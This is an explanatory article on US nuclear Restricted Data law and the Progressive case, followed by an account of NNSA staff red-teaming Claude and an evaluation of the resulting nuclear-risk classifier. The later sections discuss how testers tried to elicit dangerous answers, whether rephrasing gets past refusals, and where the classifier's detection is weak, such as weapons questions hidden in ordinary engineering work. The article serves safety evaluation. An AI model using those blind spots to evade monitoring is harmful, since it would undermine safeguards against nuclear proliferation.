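# Nuclear "Restricted Data" law and the NNSA–Anthropic partnership on AI and nuclear risk

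## What does US law treat as secret nuclear information?

Restricted Data (RD) is a category of secret information that the US Congress created in 1946 to keep knowledge of nuclear weapons and nuclear materials under government control. Congress defined the category by subject, so information can belong to it no matter who produced it, and even if no official has ever looked at it. The law matters to AI companies because chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude compose new text on whatever their users ask about, and some of that text could in principle fit the definition. Anthropic has tested Claude in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains US nuclear weapons and has staff who know which nuclear information is secret.

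### A definition by subject

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced the law of 1946, covers "all data" on:

- the "design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons";
- the production of special nuclear material, which is the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy.

Data stay in this category until the government declassifies them or moves them to another. The item on energy, read literally, covers how every nuclear power station works. Engineers can publish on civilian reactors because officials have since declassified most of that field.

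Congress first considered a narrower law. Arvin Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* describes a draft that Senator McMahon introduced in December 1945, which would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Legislators found the two hard to separate. They also doubted that the Espionage Act of 1917 gave enough protection, and early in 1946 news came of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada. The Act that became law on August 1, 1946 dropped McMahon's distinction and controlled nearly all atomic energy information. The government did not publish a general rule attempting the same distinction until half a century later.

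By 1954 American companies wanted to build power reactors, and President Eisenhower wanted to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries. Congress made only small changes to the definition, adding the word "design" and updating some terms, but it loosened the test for release. Under the 1946 Act, officials could declassify data only if publication would not "adversely affect" the common defense and security. Since 1954 they have been able to declassify data if publication carries no "undue risk". Quist points out that this test gives officials more discretion and favors openness. Congress also added industrial progress and public understanding to the reasons for spreading nuclear knowledge, and the U.S. Code still directs officials to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information. In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then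 ran the nuclear program, began to issue permits that let private firms use RD for civilian business. The Energy Department later inherited the commission's powers over RD.

Most other government secrets are National Security Information (NSI). A document becomes NSI only when an official decides, under an executive order, that it needs protection. RD needs no such decision. Information that fits the definition is RD from the moment someone originates it, which is what people mean when they call it "born secret" or "born classified". (The Act never calls RD "classified". Quist infers it from the provisions for declassifying RD.) NSI can lose its secrecy automatically on a set date, but RD is never declassified automatically, however old it is. Someone who wants an NSI document released can appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies, whereas an appeal over RD ends inside the Energy Department.

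Formerly Restricted Data is still classified, despite its name. It is information, mainly about the military use of nuclear weapons, that the Energy and Defense Departments have jointly removed from the RD category so that the armed forces can handle it much as they handle NSI. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can do something similar with information on other countries' nuclear programs.

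### How the Energy Department decides

The department's rule on these matters is *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (10 CFR part 1045), which it issued in 1997 and rewrote in 2018. The rule applies to people with access to RD and to any "person", including a corporation, who generates information that could be RD.

When a scientist at a weapons laboratory writes up a new result that fits the definition, the department immediately presumes it to be RD. A trained reviewer then compares the document with the department's classification guides, which list in detail what is secret and at what level. If no guide covers the point, the reviewer refers it to the Director of the department's Office of Classification. Meanwhile, everyone must treat the document as at least Secret, the middle of the three classification levels. The minimum used to be Confidential, one level lower, but the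 Department of Energy (2018) raised it, reasoning that most RD turns out to be Secret. The Director has 30 days to decide whether existing guidance settles the matter. If it does not, the Director makes an "initial determination" and must report the result within 90 days of receiving the document.

To classify the information, the Director must find that it fits the definition and also that its unauthorized release could "reasonably be expected to cause undue risk" to the common defense and security. Some motives are out of bounds. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare anyone embarrassment or hold back competition, and they may not withhold information that concerns only the environment or people's health and safety. The Director considers a set of published presumptions and then weighs seven criteria:

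1. whether the information is so widely known, or so obvious to experts, that classifying it would make the system less credible;
2. whether publication would help someone counter US weapons or would otherwise put them at risk;
3. whether it would hinder nonproliferation by significantly helping a potential adversary toward nuclear weapons, the materials for them or some other military use;
4. whether it would help terrorists to build a weapon, produce nuclear materials or use special nuclear material in an attack;
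5. whether publication would damage US foreign relations;
6. whether publication would benefit the public, for instance through debate, education or economic growth;
7. whether publication would help a government program, by cutting its costs or making it more acceptable to the public.

The department assigns no weights to the criteria. It added the terrorism criterion in 2018. Any help to terrorists counts under that criterion, while help to an adversary state must be significant. The Director cannot classify information if there is "significant doubt" about the need to classify it.

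The rule is much milder than "born secret" suggests. New information is secret only provisionally, until the Director decides, and doubtful cases must be resolved in favor of openness. But this leniency comes from the department, and it is not obvious that Congress allowed it. The U.S. Code uses "undue risk" as the test for declassifying data that are already RD, not as part of the definition of RD. Quist objected to the 1997 version because the Director can decide only whether information fits the definition, and a decision that it need not be secret is really a declassification, which belongs to a different official. He also doubted that the Act permits the "significant doubt" standard at all. The 2018 rewrite kept both the standard and the division between the two offices, so his objection still applies.

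The objection is weaker where the Director has ruled, since the department is unlikely to treat as secret what its own Director declined to classify. It is stronger where nobody has asked for a ruling, because the presumption then stays in place. Text from a chatbot would ordinarily be in that position, although only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make the classification decision for privately generated information, and must do so in writing.

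In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set part 1045 to lapse on July 13, 2031 unless the Secretary extended it. The department withdrew the change on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect, because of adverse public comments. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that an identical proposal was still pending at that point. Neither version would alter the definitions, criteria or presumptions, and the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations were unchanged in August 2026. A lapse would still matter because it would remove the milder rule and leave the Act's broad definition in force.

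### The published line between physics and weapons design

The presumptions come as two lists, and they are the nearest thing the public has to a line between open physics and weapons design. The Code of Federal Regulations names six areas that the department presumes to be RD:

- detailed designs, specifications and functional descriptions of nuclear explosives, including retired ones;
- the properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where the data are "principally useful only" for designing and analyzing weapons;
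- the vulnerability of US weapons to sabotage, countermeasures or unauthorized use;
- weapons logistics and performance, such as specific deployments and yields;
- details of the critical steps or components in producing nuclear materials;
- features of military reactors, above all naval ones, that civilian power reactors do not share or need.

The list of areas presumed unclassified has fourteen entries. The first is basic science, including mathematics, physics, engineering and medicine. The list also includes civilian power reactors and their fuel cycle, except for uranium enrichment technology. It covers magnetic confinement fusion, uranium and thorium ores, the general effects of nuclear weapons, and general descriptions of how nuclear materials are produced. It also covers the ordinary physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure. Several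 entries concern the government's own activities, including the dates and approximate yields of US nuclear tests and the kinds of waste from weapons work.

The same subjects appear on both lists. Some information about reactors, materials and production processes is open and some is secret, usually depending on the amount of detail, the physical conditions or the purpose the data serve. The table sorts six kinds of question that a user might ask a chatbot.

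| What the user asks about | Entry that fits | Starting presumption |
|---|---|---|
| How nuclear fission works | Basic science | Unclassified |
| How a civilian power reactor runs | Civilian power reactors | Unclassified |
| The general theory of producing nuclear materials | General descriptions of production processes | Unclassified |
| The details of a critical step in that production | Critical steps or components | RD |
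| How a material behaves in a nuclear explosion | Material properties in nuclear explosions | RD, if useful mainly for weapons work |
| The detailed design of a weapon | Detailed designs of nuclear explosives | RD |

These presumptions are only starting points. The department explains that "generally" means as a rule, though not in every case, and that anyone arguing for a different answer should begin from the presumption. The lists also apply to information rather than to questions, so a vague reply to a question about weapon design may contain nothing secret, while a very detailed reply to an innocent question about production may reveal something secret.

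The first two rows of the table and the last are easy to apply, but the middle rows are harder. The department does not define "general" or "critical" in the rule, so a user who starts with the theory of a production process and keeps asking for slightly more detail will at some point leave the open category, and the published text does not specify where. Enrichment is particularly difficult. The department left it out of the entry on civilian reactors, but a general description of an enrichment process still fits the entry on production processes. A developer therefore cannot sort questions about enrichment by topic and has to judge how detailed each answer is.

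The entries on materials raise a different difficulty. One covers uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure, and another covers conditions in nuclear explosions, but neither mentions the very wide range of temperatures and pressures in between. Even at the extreme end, the test is what the data are useful for, and people can disagree about that when a weapons designer and an astrophysicist both want the same measurement.

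The Director may classify new information even in a declassified subject area, unless that information has already spread widely in the open literature. Quist notes that officials had earlier read the Act as ruling out any reclassification of declassified RD, so this power was something of a departure when it appeared in the 1997 rule.

The hardest problem for an AI developer is probably that unclassified facts can become classified when combined. In what the department calls classification by association, two or more unclassified facts form a classified statement when someone puts them together in a specific way. In classification by compilation, a large number of unclassified items can merit secrecy because of how someone selected and arranged them, or because the collection is so complete. A chatbot mostly selects and arranges information when it answers a technical question, so a developer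 could confirm that every sentence in an answer has a public source and still not know whether the answer as a whole is RD.

The department settles such points topic by topic in its classification guides. It reviews the guides at least every five years and adds new initial determinations as appropriate. Agency heads must limit the guides to people with a need to know, even when the guides are unclassified. Outsiders can therefore read the headings in the two lists, but only the government and its contractors have the detail that would decide a borderline case.

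Under the rule, anyone who generates or possesses material that potentially contains RD, and who intends to release it publicly, must first have the Office of Classification or another authorized Energy Department official review it. That is workable for a journal article, but a chatbot's answer reaches the user within seconds, and a developer could hardly submit each one for review beforehand. The department does not seem to have had chatbot developers in mind. When it assessed in 2018 whom the rewritten rule would affect, it counted federal agencies and a "very small" number of private entities that already had access to RD.

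## Can information be secret if someone worked it out from public sources?

The Energy Department says it can. One federal judge, Robert Warren, agreed in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), when he stopped a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb by a writer who had never held a security clearance. The government dropped the case before a higher court could review the ruling, and the magazine then ran the article. Warren's opinion is still the main authority, though a weak one, on whether Restricted Data law binds people who work from public sources.

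### The Progressive case

In 1978 the editors of *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate the secrecy around US nuclear weapons. Morland had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. Over six months he pieced together an account from published material, tours of weapons plants and interviews with government employees. The Department of Energy had allowed the visits, and he usually told people what he was working on. He never had access to classified documents, though someone may have let a classified idea slip in conversation. He and his editors hoped that demystifying the weapons would bring more people into the debate about disarmament.

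On February 27, 1979, the department received the article with a letter from the managing editor asking it to verify the technical details. The director of classification and another official concluded that a significant portion was RD. The department told the editors this by telephone on March 1 and in person on March 2, and offered to help rewrite the secret passages so the rest could be published. The magazine refused on March 7. The government sued the next day, and on March 9 Warren issued a temporary order against publication. On March 26, he heard arguments on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction.

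Both sides relied on sworn written statements from experts, whom nobody cross-examined. Some of these statements were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances to read them, but Morland and the editors would not sign the secrecy agreements that came with a clearance. Their lawyers therefore could not tell them what the government had said in the closed hearings.

The government admitted that some of the article's contents were already public, but argued that a court should compare the practical effect of the earlier disclosures with that of the new one. It said the article was dangerous because it set out "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript. The magazine replied that any diligent researcher could find the same information,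 and that other countries already had it or could get it. Theodore Postol, who worked at the department's Argonne laboratory, said that a competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article.

Warren sided with the government. He concluded that Morland's article contained concepts that were vital to the weapon and that he could not find in the public realm. Other parts had appeared in scattered public sources, but he judged the article more comprehensive, accurate and detailed than anything in print. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones, asking the right questions and guessing correctly. He compared this to the work of G. I. Taylor, a British physicist who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. On this reasoning, information that someone pieces together from public sources can still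 be secret.

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country develop one faster by helping it avoid some approaches that don't work.

The Act forbids disclosing RD with "reason to believe" that it will be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. The magazine asked how it could have such a reason if the information was already available. Warren found that it did, noting that not all the data was public "in the same fashion, if it is available at all". He did not explain what an editor would have to know. The department's warnings of March 1 and 2, which he recorded in his findings, probably mattered, because the editors could hardly say afterward that they had never thought of the possible harm. His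 finding is also looser than the statute. The Act requires reason to believe that the data "will be utilized" in a harmful way, whereas Warren found reason to believe that publication "would injure" the country or help another one. Under his reading, the government need not point to anyone who would use the data.

Before issuing the injunction, Warren offered the parties ten days of mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives. They did not agree, and he barred the magazine from publishing the Restricted Data in the article.

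Over the next six months the secret leaked in other ways. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two detailed weapons reports on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified them by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that such a mistake did not put them in the public domain. Scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's court statements had tacitly confirmed Morland's account, and that nobody could have learned this confirmation from open sources. The department classified their letter, and a student newspaper printed it. Then Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, described in a letter to another senator how much he had deduced from public material. The *Madison Press Connection*, a Wisconsin newspaper, published the letter on September 16.

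The government then moved to drop the case as moot. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* on October 1, 1979, without issuing an opinion on the merits. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story that November, and in 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

### What the ruling is worth

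The precedent is one trial judge's preliminary ruling. Warren decided within three weeks, on written evidence, that the government would probably win, and no court reached a final judgment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes the case as the only one in which a court squarely addressed born secrets, and the ruling as not binding beyond the original court's jurisdiction. The ruling is weaker than that suggests, because a district judge's ruling does not bind any other judge, even in the same district. A government lawyer could still cite it as persuasive, and would have little else to cite.

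The ruling is also narrower than the phrase "born secret" implies. Warren held that the Act applies to journalists, that publishing in a magazine counts as disclosure, and that the provisions were not too vague or too broad as applied to this article. But he relied on a finding that the article contained something new. He did not decide whether the government could suppress an article in which every idea, and every connection between the ideas, was already in print.

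### The First Amendment argument

The magazine's case rested on the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. American courts presume that prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication, is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court left room for rare exceptions, such as a wartime order against publishing the sailing dates of troopships. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. Justice Stewart wrote in that case that the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

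Warren treated Morland's article as the modern counterpart of troop movements. He reasoned that wrongly stopping it would infringe an important right, but someone could later correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation", which nobody could undo. He also distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and not covered by a specific statute like the one Congress had passed to control RD. The statute matters less than he suggested, because Congress cannot override the First Amendment, and Warren himself concluded that the harm would have justified an injunction even without the Act.

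Warren's reasoning is weakest on immediacy. He described a slow harm, in which a country that already wanted a hydrogen bomb might get one sooner. He in effect let the severity of the harm make up for its lack of immediacy, and a judge who reasons that way could suppress a great deal of science by imagining a bad enough outcome. The Federation of American Scientists had told him in its brief that recombinant DNA might one day raise the same conflict.

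Still, hardly anyone argued that the Constitution protects the publication of every weapon design. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, told Morland that such designs should stay secret. Alexander Bickel, a constitutional scholar, had told the court in the Pentagon Papers case that he would draw the line at the hydrogen bomb. An exception for weapon designs seems defensible, but it would not justify the Act's entire definition of Restricted Data, which also covers the production of nuclear materials and their use for energy. Someone could accept Warren's result and still reject the idea that most of the information the Act covers is secret from the moment it is created.

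The two sides also disagreed about whether the technical details had political value. Warren found "no plausible reason" why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe, and the details were his evidence because they showed how far an amateur could get. Morland later objected, in an article that Mark and Scher quote, that the doctrine exempts from the First Amendment the one public policy that has ever risked the nation's survival.

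Recent scholarship has done little to resolve the question. Mark and Scher, who work at AI safety organizations, consider whether Congress could classify AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. They conclude that using such a scheme to block publication would be a "classic prior restraint", and that the government would have to meet the 1971 test each time. They regard the Act's born-secret provisions as good law until Congress or the Supreme Court decides otherwise. In their view, a classification label does not restrain anyone until the government goes to court. That seems to understate the label's effect, because an author who fears prosecution may stay silent without an injunction.

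They also suggest that the government had direct evidence for restraining nuclear research because it knew how destructive the bomb was. But the 1979 dispute was over what effect a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb would have. The evidence on that was much thinner than the evidence of the bomb's destructiveness, which nobody disputed.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which Mark and Scher apply to AI licensing, may help the government more. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The government could also use the ruling to defend punishing an author after publication, when the special test for prior restraint no longer applies. Courts have had few chances to consider these questions, partly because a trial over leaked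 secrets can expose more secrets.

### When a private person creates the information

The problem hardly arises for ordinary classified information. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) explains that officials can classify information under the executive order only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced. The Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter for the Federation of American Scientists, said that if a citizen thought of a weapon design and scribbled it on a napkin, the government could hypothetically claim a right to seize the napkin. He added that, apart from the preliminary injunction of 1979, courts had never tested whether such controls are constitutional.

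After public interest groups criticized the idea, the department limited the power to its Secretary and Deputy Secretary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, neither can delegate the decision. The department must announce it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, but the notice need not give any details and must protect the private party's interests. An older version of the rule, printed beside the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013), required the official to decide "personally and in writing". The current text omits "personally", but the ban on delegation has much the same effect.

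The department published the first such notice on June 26, 2001. It concerned SILEX, a laser process for enriching uranium. An Australian company had been developing the process since 1992, and the American company USEC had bought the rights to develop it further. According to the Federal Register (2001), the Secretary classified "certain elements" of the process. The notice does not identify them. The owners did not contest the decision, so no court considered it.

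Secrecy News later corrected its claim that SILEX was the only case of its kind. The director of the Office of Classification recalled at least one other, involving a similar laser technology. A former director remembered that in the early 1970s the government had treated some laser fusion work by KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission also told "any person" working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification.

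The best-known private design is probably that of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed an atomic bomb on paper from unclassified sources as coursework in 1976. Popular accounts often add the unproven claim that the government classified his paper. Neither official mentioned Phillips to Secrecy News, which counts slightly against the claim. But both were speaking from memory, and the government had no duty to publish such decisions in 1976. If the born-secret reading is right, it matters little whether the government classified the paper, because any RD in it was secret as soon as Phillips wrote it.

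That reading is hard to reconcile with the rule on private information, because if everything in the definition is secret from birth, it is not obvious what the Secretary's signature adds. The older wording was that the Department of Energy "may classify RD which is privately generated", which suggests that the information was RD before anyone signed. The current wording is that the department may classify privately generated information "as RD", which sounds more like a decision that creates the status. The difference is weak evidence of a change in meaning, since the department described it as a rewording for clarity when it revised the regulations in 2018. When the department proposed the original rule, in *Information Classification* (1997), it said that its criteria for new information de-emphasized the born-classified concept but did not abolish it, and that only an amendment to the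 Act could do so.

The signature requirement may not protect everyone who works privately, either. The correction in Secrecy News treats Morland's case as a different kind of dispute from SILEX, which was a new invention, because Morland had arrived at information that the government had already generated and classified. If the department reads the rule the same way, the Secretary has to sign for a private invention but not when someone reconstructs existing weapons knowledge from public sources. The text of the rule does not draw this distinction, so a person who did that could argue that the rule covers them too.

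### When public facts become secret together

The department's current rules on classification by association and by compilation closely resemble the government's argument about joined concepts. If a specific association of facts is secret, a trained reviewer may classify the document, and must mark each of the associated portions as secret if the document is marked paragraph by paragraph. To classify a compilation, the reviewer needs an entry in a classification guide that covers the collection; otherwise, the Director of the Office of Classification decides. Reviewers never mark individual portions of a compilation, presumably because no single item in it is the secret.

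The Code of Federal Regulations does not explain how these powers fit with the rule on private information. An author with no government contract could combine public facts into a statement that a reviewer would immediately classify if it appeared in a laboratory report. If the combination is new, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary should have to decide whether to classify it. If a guide already lists the combined statement as classified, the department could say that it is only recognizing an existing secret, as it did with Morland. The public cannot read the guides, so the author can find out which situation applies only by asking the department.

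A combination of facts that has already been published may still be RD. An unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify RD, although the Department of Energy will consider declassifying it if the disclosure is authoritative or credible enough. People with access to RD must not confirm that published information is classified or accurate, because doing so can do more damage than the publication did. A researcher who uses only published sources may therefore be copying RD and have no way to check with the people who would know.

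## Why did Anthropic need the government to test Claude's nuclear knowledge?

Anthropic cannot reliably tell whether Claude's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. A correct answer may be Restricted Data (RD), and the people who know it are not allowed to share it with anyone who lacks access. In April 2024, Anthropic therefore began letting NNSA staff question Claude. It needed them mainly to judge how accurate and sensitive Claude's answers about weapons were, and it could have done much of the other testing alone.

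### Who may see the answers

An evaluator normally scores a model against an answer key. For reactor physics, the key can come from a textbook, but for weapon design, much of it is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022) requires anyone seeing classified information to have the right clearance, a need to know that particular information and a signed nondisclosure agreement.

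Access to RD requires a clearance called a Q authorization, although a lesser one, called an L, is enough for RD at the Confidential level. A Top Secret clearance gives access to National Security Information and Formerly Restricted Data at every level, but it does not include a Q or an L. An AI company could therefore employ people with Top Secret clearances for military work and still have nobody who may look at the nuclear answers. It also could not get a few employees cleared in case they were needed later, because the department does not process clearances for "unspecified classified work" or to build a reserve of cleared staff. With rare exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

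These restrictions come from the Act itself. Before anyone gets access to RD, the government must normally investigate the person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the department must decide that access will not endanger the common defense and security. Contractors must agree in writing to keep RD from employees who have not been through this investigation and review.

Private companies can hold Restricted Data. The weapons laboratories' contractors do, and so can firms with civilian access permits under the Code of Federal Regulations, though such a permit would hardly help with questions about weapon design. A government contract might help, because a few Anthropic employees could then obtain Q clearances. But they could not share what they learned with the colleagues who train Claude unless those colleagues had the same access.

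### Why experts cannot simply say yes or no

A company can't simply show Claude's answers to a cleared scientist and ask whether they are right, because the no-comment rule in the Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to RD to confirm the accuracy of suspected RD in the open literature. In practice they have to avoid denials too. If scientists corrected the wrong answers and kept quiet about the rest, people could infer that the rest were right. Chatbots make this problem worse, since an outsider could have one write a hundred variants of an answer and use the scientists' denials to rule out the wrong ones.

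The rule refers only to the open literature, and a private test conversation is arguably not literature. That gap wouldn't help a company much, because a scientist who confirmed a secret answer would be telling an uncleared person which of many possible answers was true, which the access rules are meant to prevent.

Published sources cannot fully replace the answer key either. A leak does not by itself declassify RD, so a company that finds one of Claude's answers on a website learns only that someone else wrote the same thing, which could be a guess, a mistake or a real secret. A cleared scientist could not solve this by compiling a key from public sources, because anyone with access to RD who puts suspected RD from the open literature into a document must submit that document for review.

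### What a company can test alone

Anthropic called evaluating these risks "challenging for a private company acting alone", but did not claim that the law forbids a company to try.

A company can do a lot of testing without the government's help. Physicists without security clearances can check its model's knowledge of open subjects, such as basic science and civilian reactors, against published work. The company can also test whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether users can get past a refusal by rephrasing them, since neither test requires anyone to know the right answers to those requests.

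Uncleared experts could go further and judge answers about weapons by doing the physics themselves. Morland worked out a lot with much less training, but he could not be sure he was right, which is one reason his editors wrote to the department. An evaluator in the same position could raise the alarm over confident nonsense or dismiss a correct answer because it looked implausible. The more successful such a test was, the more likely the company's files would be to contain RD, with whatever legal risk that carries.

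A company needs government experts to distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from safe ones accurately, so that it can block the dangerous ones without blocking the rest. I see no obvious substitute for them in that task. Without their help, a cautious company could have Claude refuse every question that came near weapons, but this would turn away many students and engineers, since the same subjects appear on both the open and the secret side of the department's line.

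### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA's staff began by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to make it produce dangerous answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the pilot would run through February 2025 and also cover the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. Anthropic believed no leading AI model had run in a top secret environment before.

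Anthropic had people who already knew the nuclear secrets test the model, so nobody had to share those secrets with Anthropic. The testers could recognize a correct answer and discuss it with colleagues who had the same access.

Outsiders learned very little from the testing because Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. Claude may have refused the testers' questions, answered them incorrectly or answered them correctly, and each outcome would call for a different response.

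After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could access, and Anthropic used it to build an AI classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

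The two sides then had to check that the AI classifier worked, but the NNSA could not share its classified knowledge and Anthropic could not share its users' private conversations. So they tested it on invented conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA, generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

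This procedure almost entirely avoids the need for an answer key, because the NNSA had to say only whether a prompt looked worrying, not whether Claude's answer was accurate. The drawback is that the AI classifier cannot determine whether a particular answer is RD. It can only pick out conversations that resemble the ones the NNSA worries about.

### What the test results show

When Anthropic announced the AI classifier in August 2025, it reported that the program had caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, had raised no false alarms and had labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. It did not give the number of prompts of each kind, but the proportions follow from these figures. With no false alarms, every error was a concerning prompt that the AI classifier missed. Those misses were 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all the prompts, so:

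share of prompts that were concerning = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300 prompts. In a set of 300, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the AI classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

The test produced no false alarms, but its 81 benign prompts are too few to support Anthropic's suggestion that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. An AI classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 44% chance of making no mistakes on 81 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, the chance would be about 5%, so by the usual statistical standard the test rules out only rates above 3.6%.

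A rate of 3.6% would be a serious problem because most real users are harmless. Suppose 100,000 conversations touched on nuclear subjects and 100 of them were concerning. The AI classifier would catch about 95 of those but also flag roughly 3,600 harmless conversations. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show whether it is.

The overall accuracy figure is even less informative, because it depends on the mix of prompts. A program that never flagged anything would score 27% on Anthropic's test and 99.9% on those 100,000 conversations.

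These calculations also assume that real conversations resemble the invented ones. Anthropic refined the AI classifier over several rounds but did not say whether the final figures came from new prompts. If they came from prompts already used for tuning, they probably overstate the classifier's accuracy.

Anthropic then ran the AI classifier on a percentage of Claude's real traffic. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. This is a sensible remedy, but Anthropic did not publish how many false alarms there were or how many remained after the second step.

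Anthropic did report one success, in which the AI classifier flagged deliberately concerning prompts that some of the company's own red teamers sent Claude without knowing the classifier was running. This is modest evidence, since people trying to provoke a model are probably easier to spot than someone who hides a weapons question inside ordinary engineering work. Missed conversations are also much harder to count than false alarms, because nobody has a reason to look at them.

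### Can Claude reveal secrets it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon "security theater". She argues that a large language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the AI classifier is moot.

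Her argument is a good reason not to be reassured by a clean red-teaming result. A model that contains no secret information will pass any test for secrets, however badly the testers choose their questions, so the testers could not tell whether their prompts were thorough. A list of warning signs drawn from such a test might also miss what a model containing more information would make possible.

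The conclusion that the AI classifier is moot is harder to accept. Claude could produce RD even if its developers never gave it classified documents. Public text may contain leaked RD, and a model may also combine public facts into something secret or work out a secret for itself. How well Claude can do this depends on its reasoning as much as its training data, and only someone who knows the classified information can check its answers.

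Anthropic has justified the work partly as a precaution, saying that models need closer monitoring as they become more capable. On that view, an AI classifier could be worth having before a model is dangerous. The classifier also detects people who are looking for weapons information, whether or not Claude could supply it. The unpublished findings would show how far the work was a response to something the NNSA saw rather than a precaution.

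### The break with the government in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic's work with the Energy Department went well beyond testing. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, was expanding its scientists' access to Claude, and Anthropic expected the expansion to support work on nuclear deterrence as well as energy and materials. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* listed Anthropic among the partners in the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI.

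On February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). President Trump told agencies to stop immediately but gave those already using Anthropic's products, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. The dispute did not concern RD. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

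The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on March 4. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026), this barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced a broader ban, under which no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban could have applied to cloud providers as well.

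An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It remains unclear whether the testing continued. NNSA staff have to run Claude to red team it, so an official who read the order strictly would have had to stop, even though people don't usually think of red teaming as using a product.

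Anthropic runs the AI classifier and already has the nuclear risk indicators, so it does not need the government to operate the classifier day to day. Without the partnership, though, Anthropic would lose the NNSA's help in updating the indicators and judging what newer models know. A company is least able to do these parts of the work itself, and a dispute over an unrelated military contract put that help in doubt.

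Meanwhile, the government has improved its own facilities. On June 30, 2026, the NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that connects its laboratories, plants and other sites. It is the first cloud authorized enterprise-wide to process RD up to the Secret level, and it will host the NNSA's first Genesis Mission projects.

That authorization matters because RD is a category of information, separate from secrecy levels such as Top Secret. The 2024 environment was publicly described as "top secret", which does not establish that it could hold RD, although it may have had a narrower approval of its own. Without one, the testers could have used their knowledge to judge Claude's answers, but could not properly have typed RD into a prompt or stored an answer key containing RD next to the model. A cloud cleared for Secret RD would in principle allow both. The NNSA has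 announced that cloud for weapons engineering, simulation and data analysis, and did not mention Anthropic or testing commercial models.

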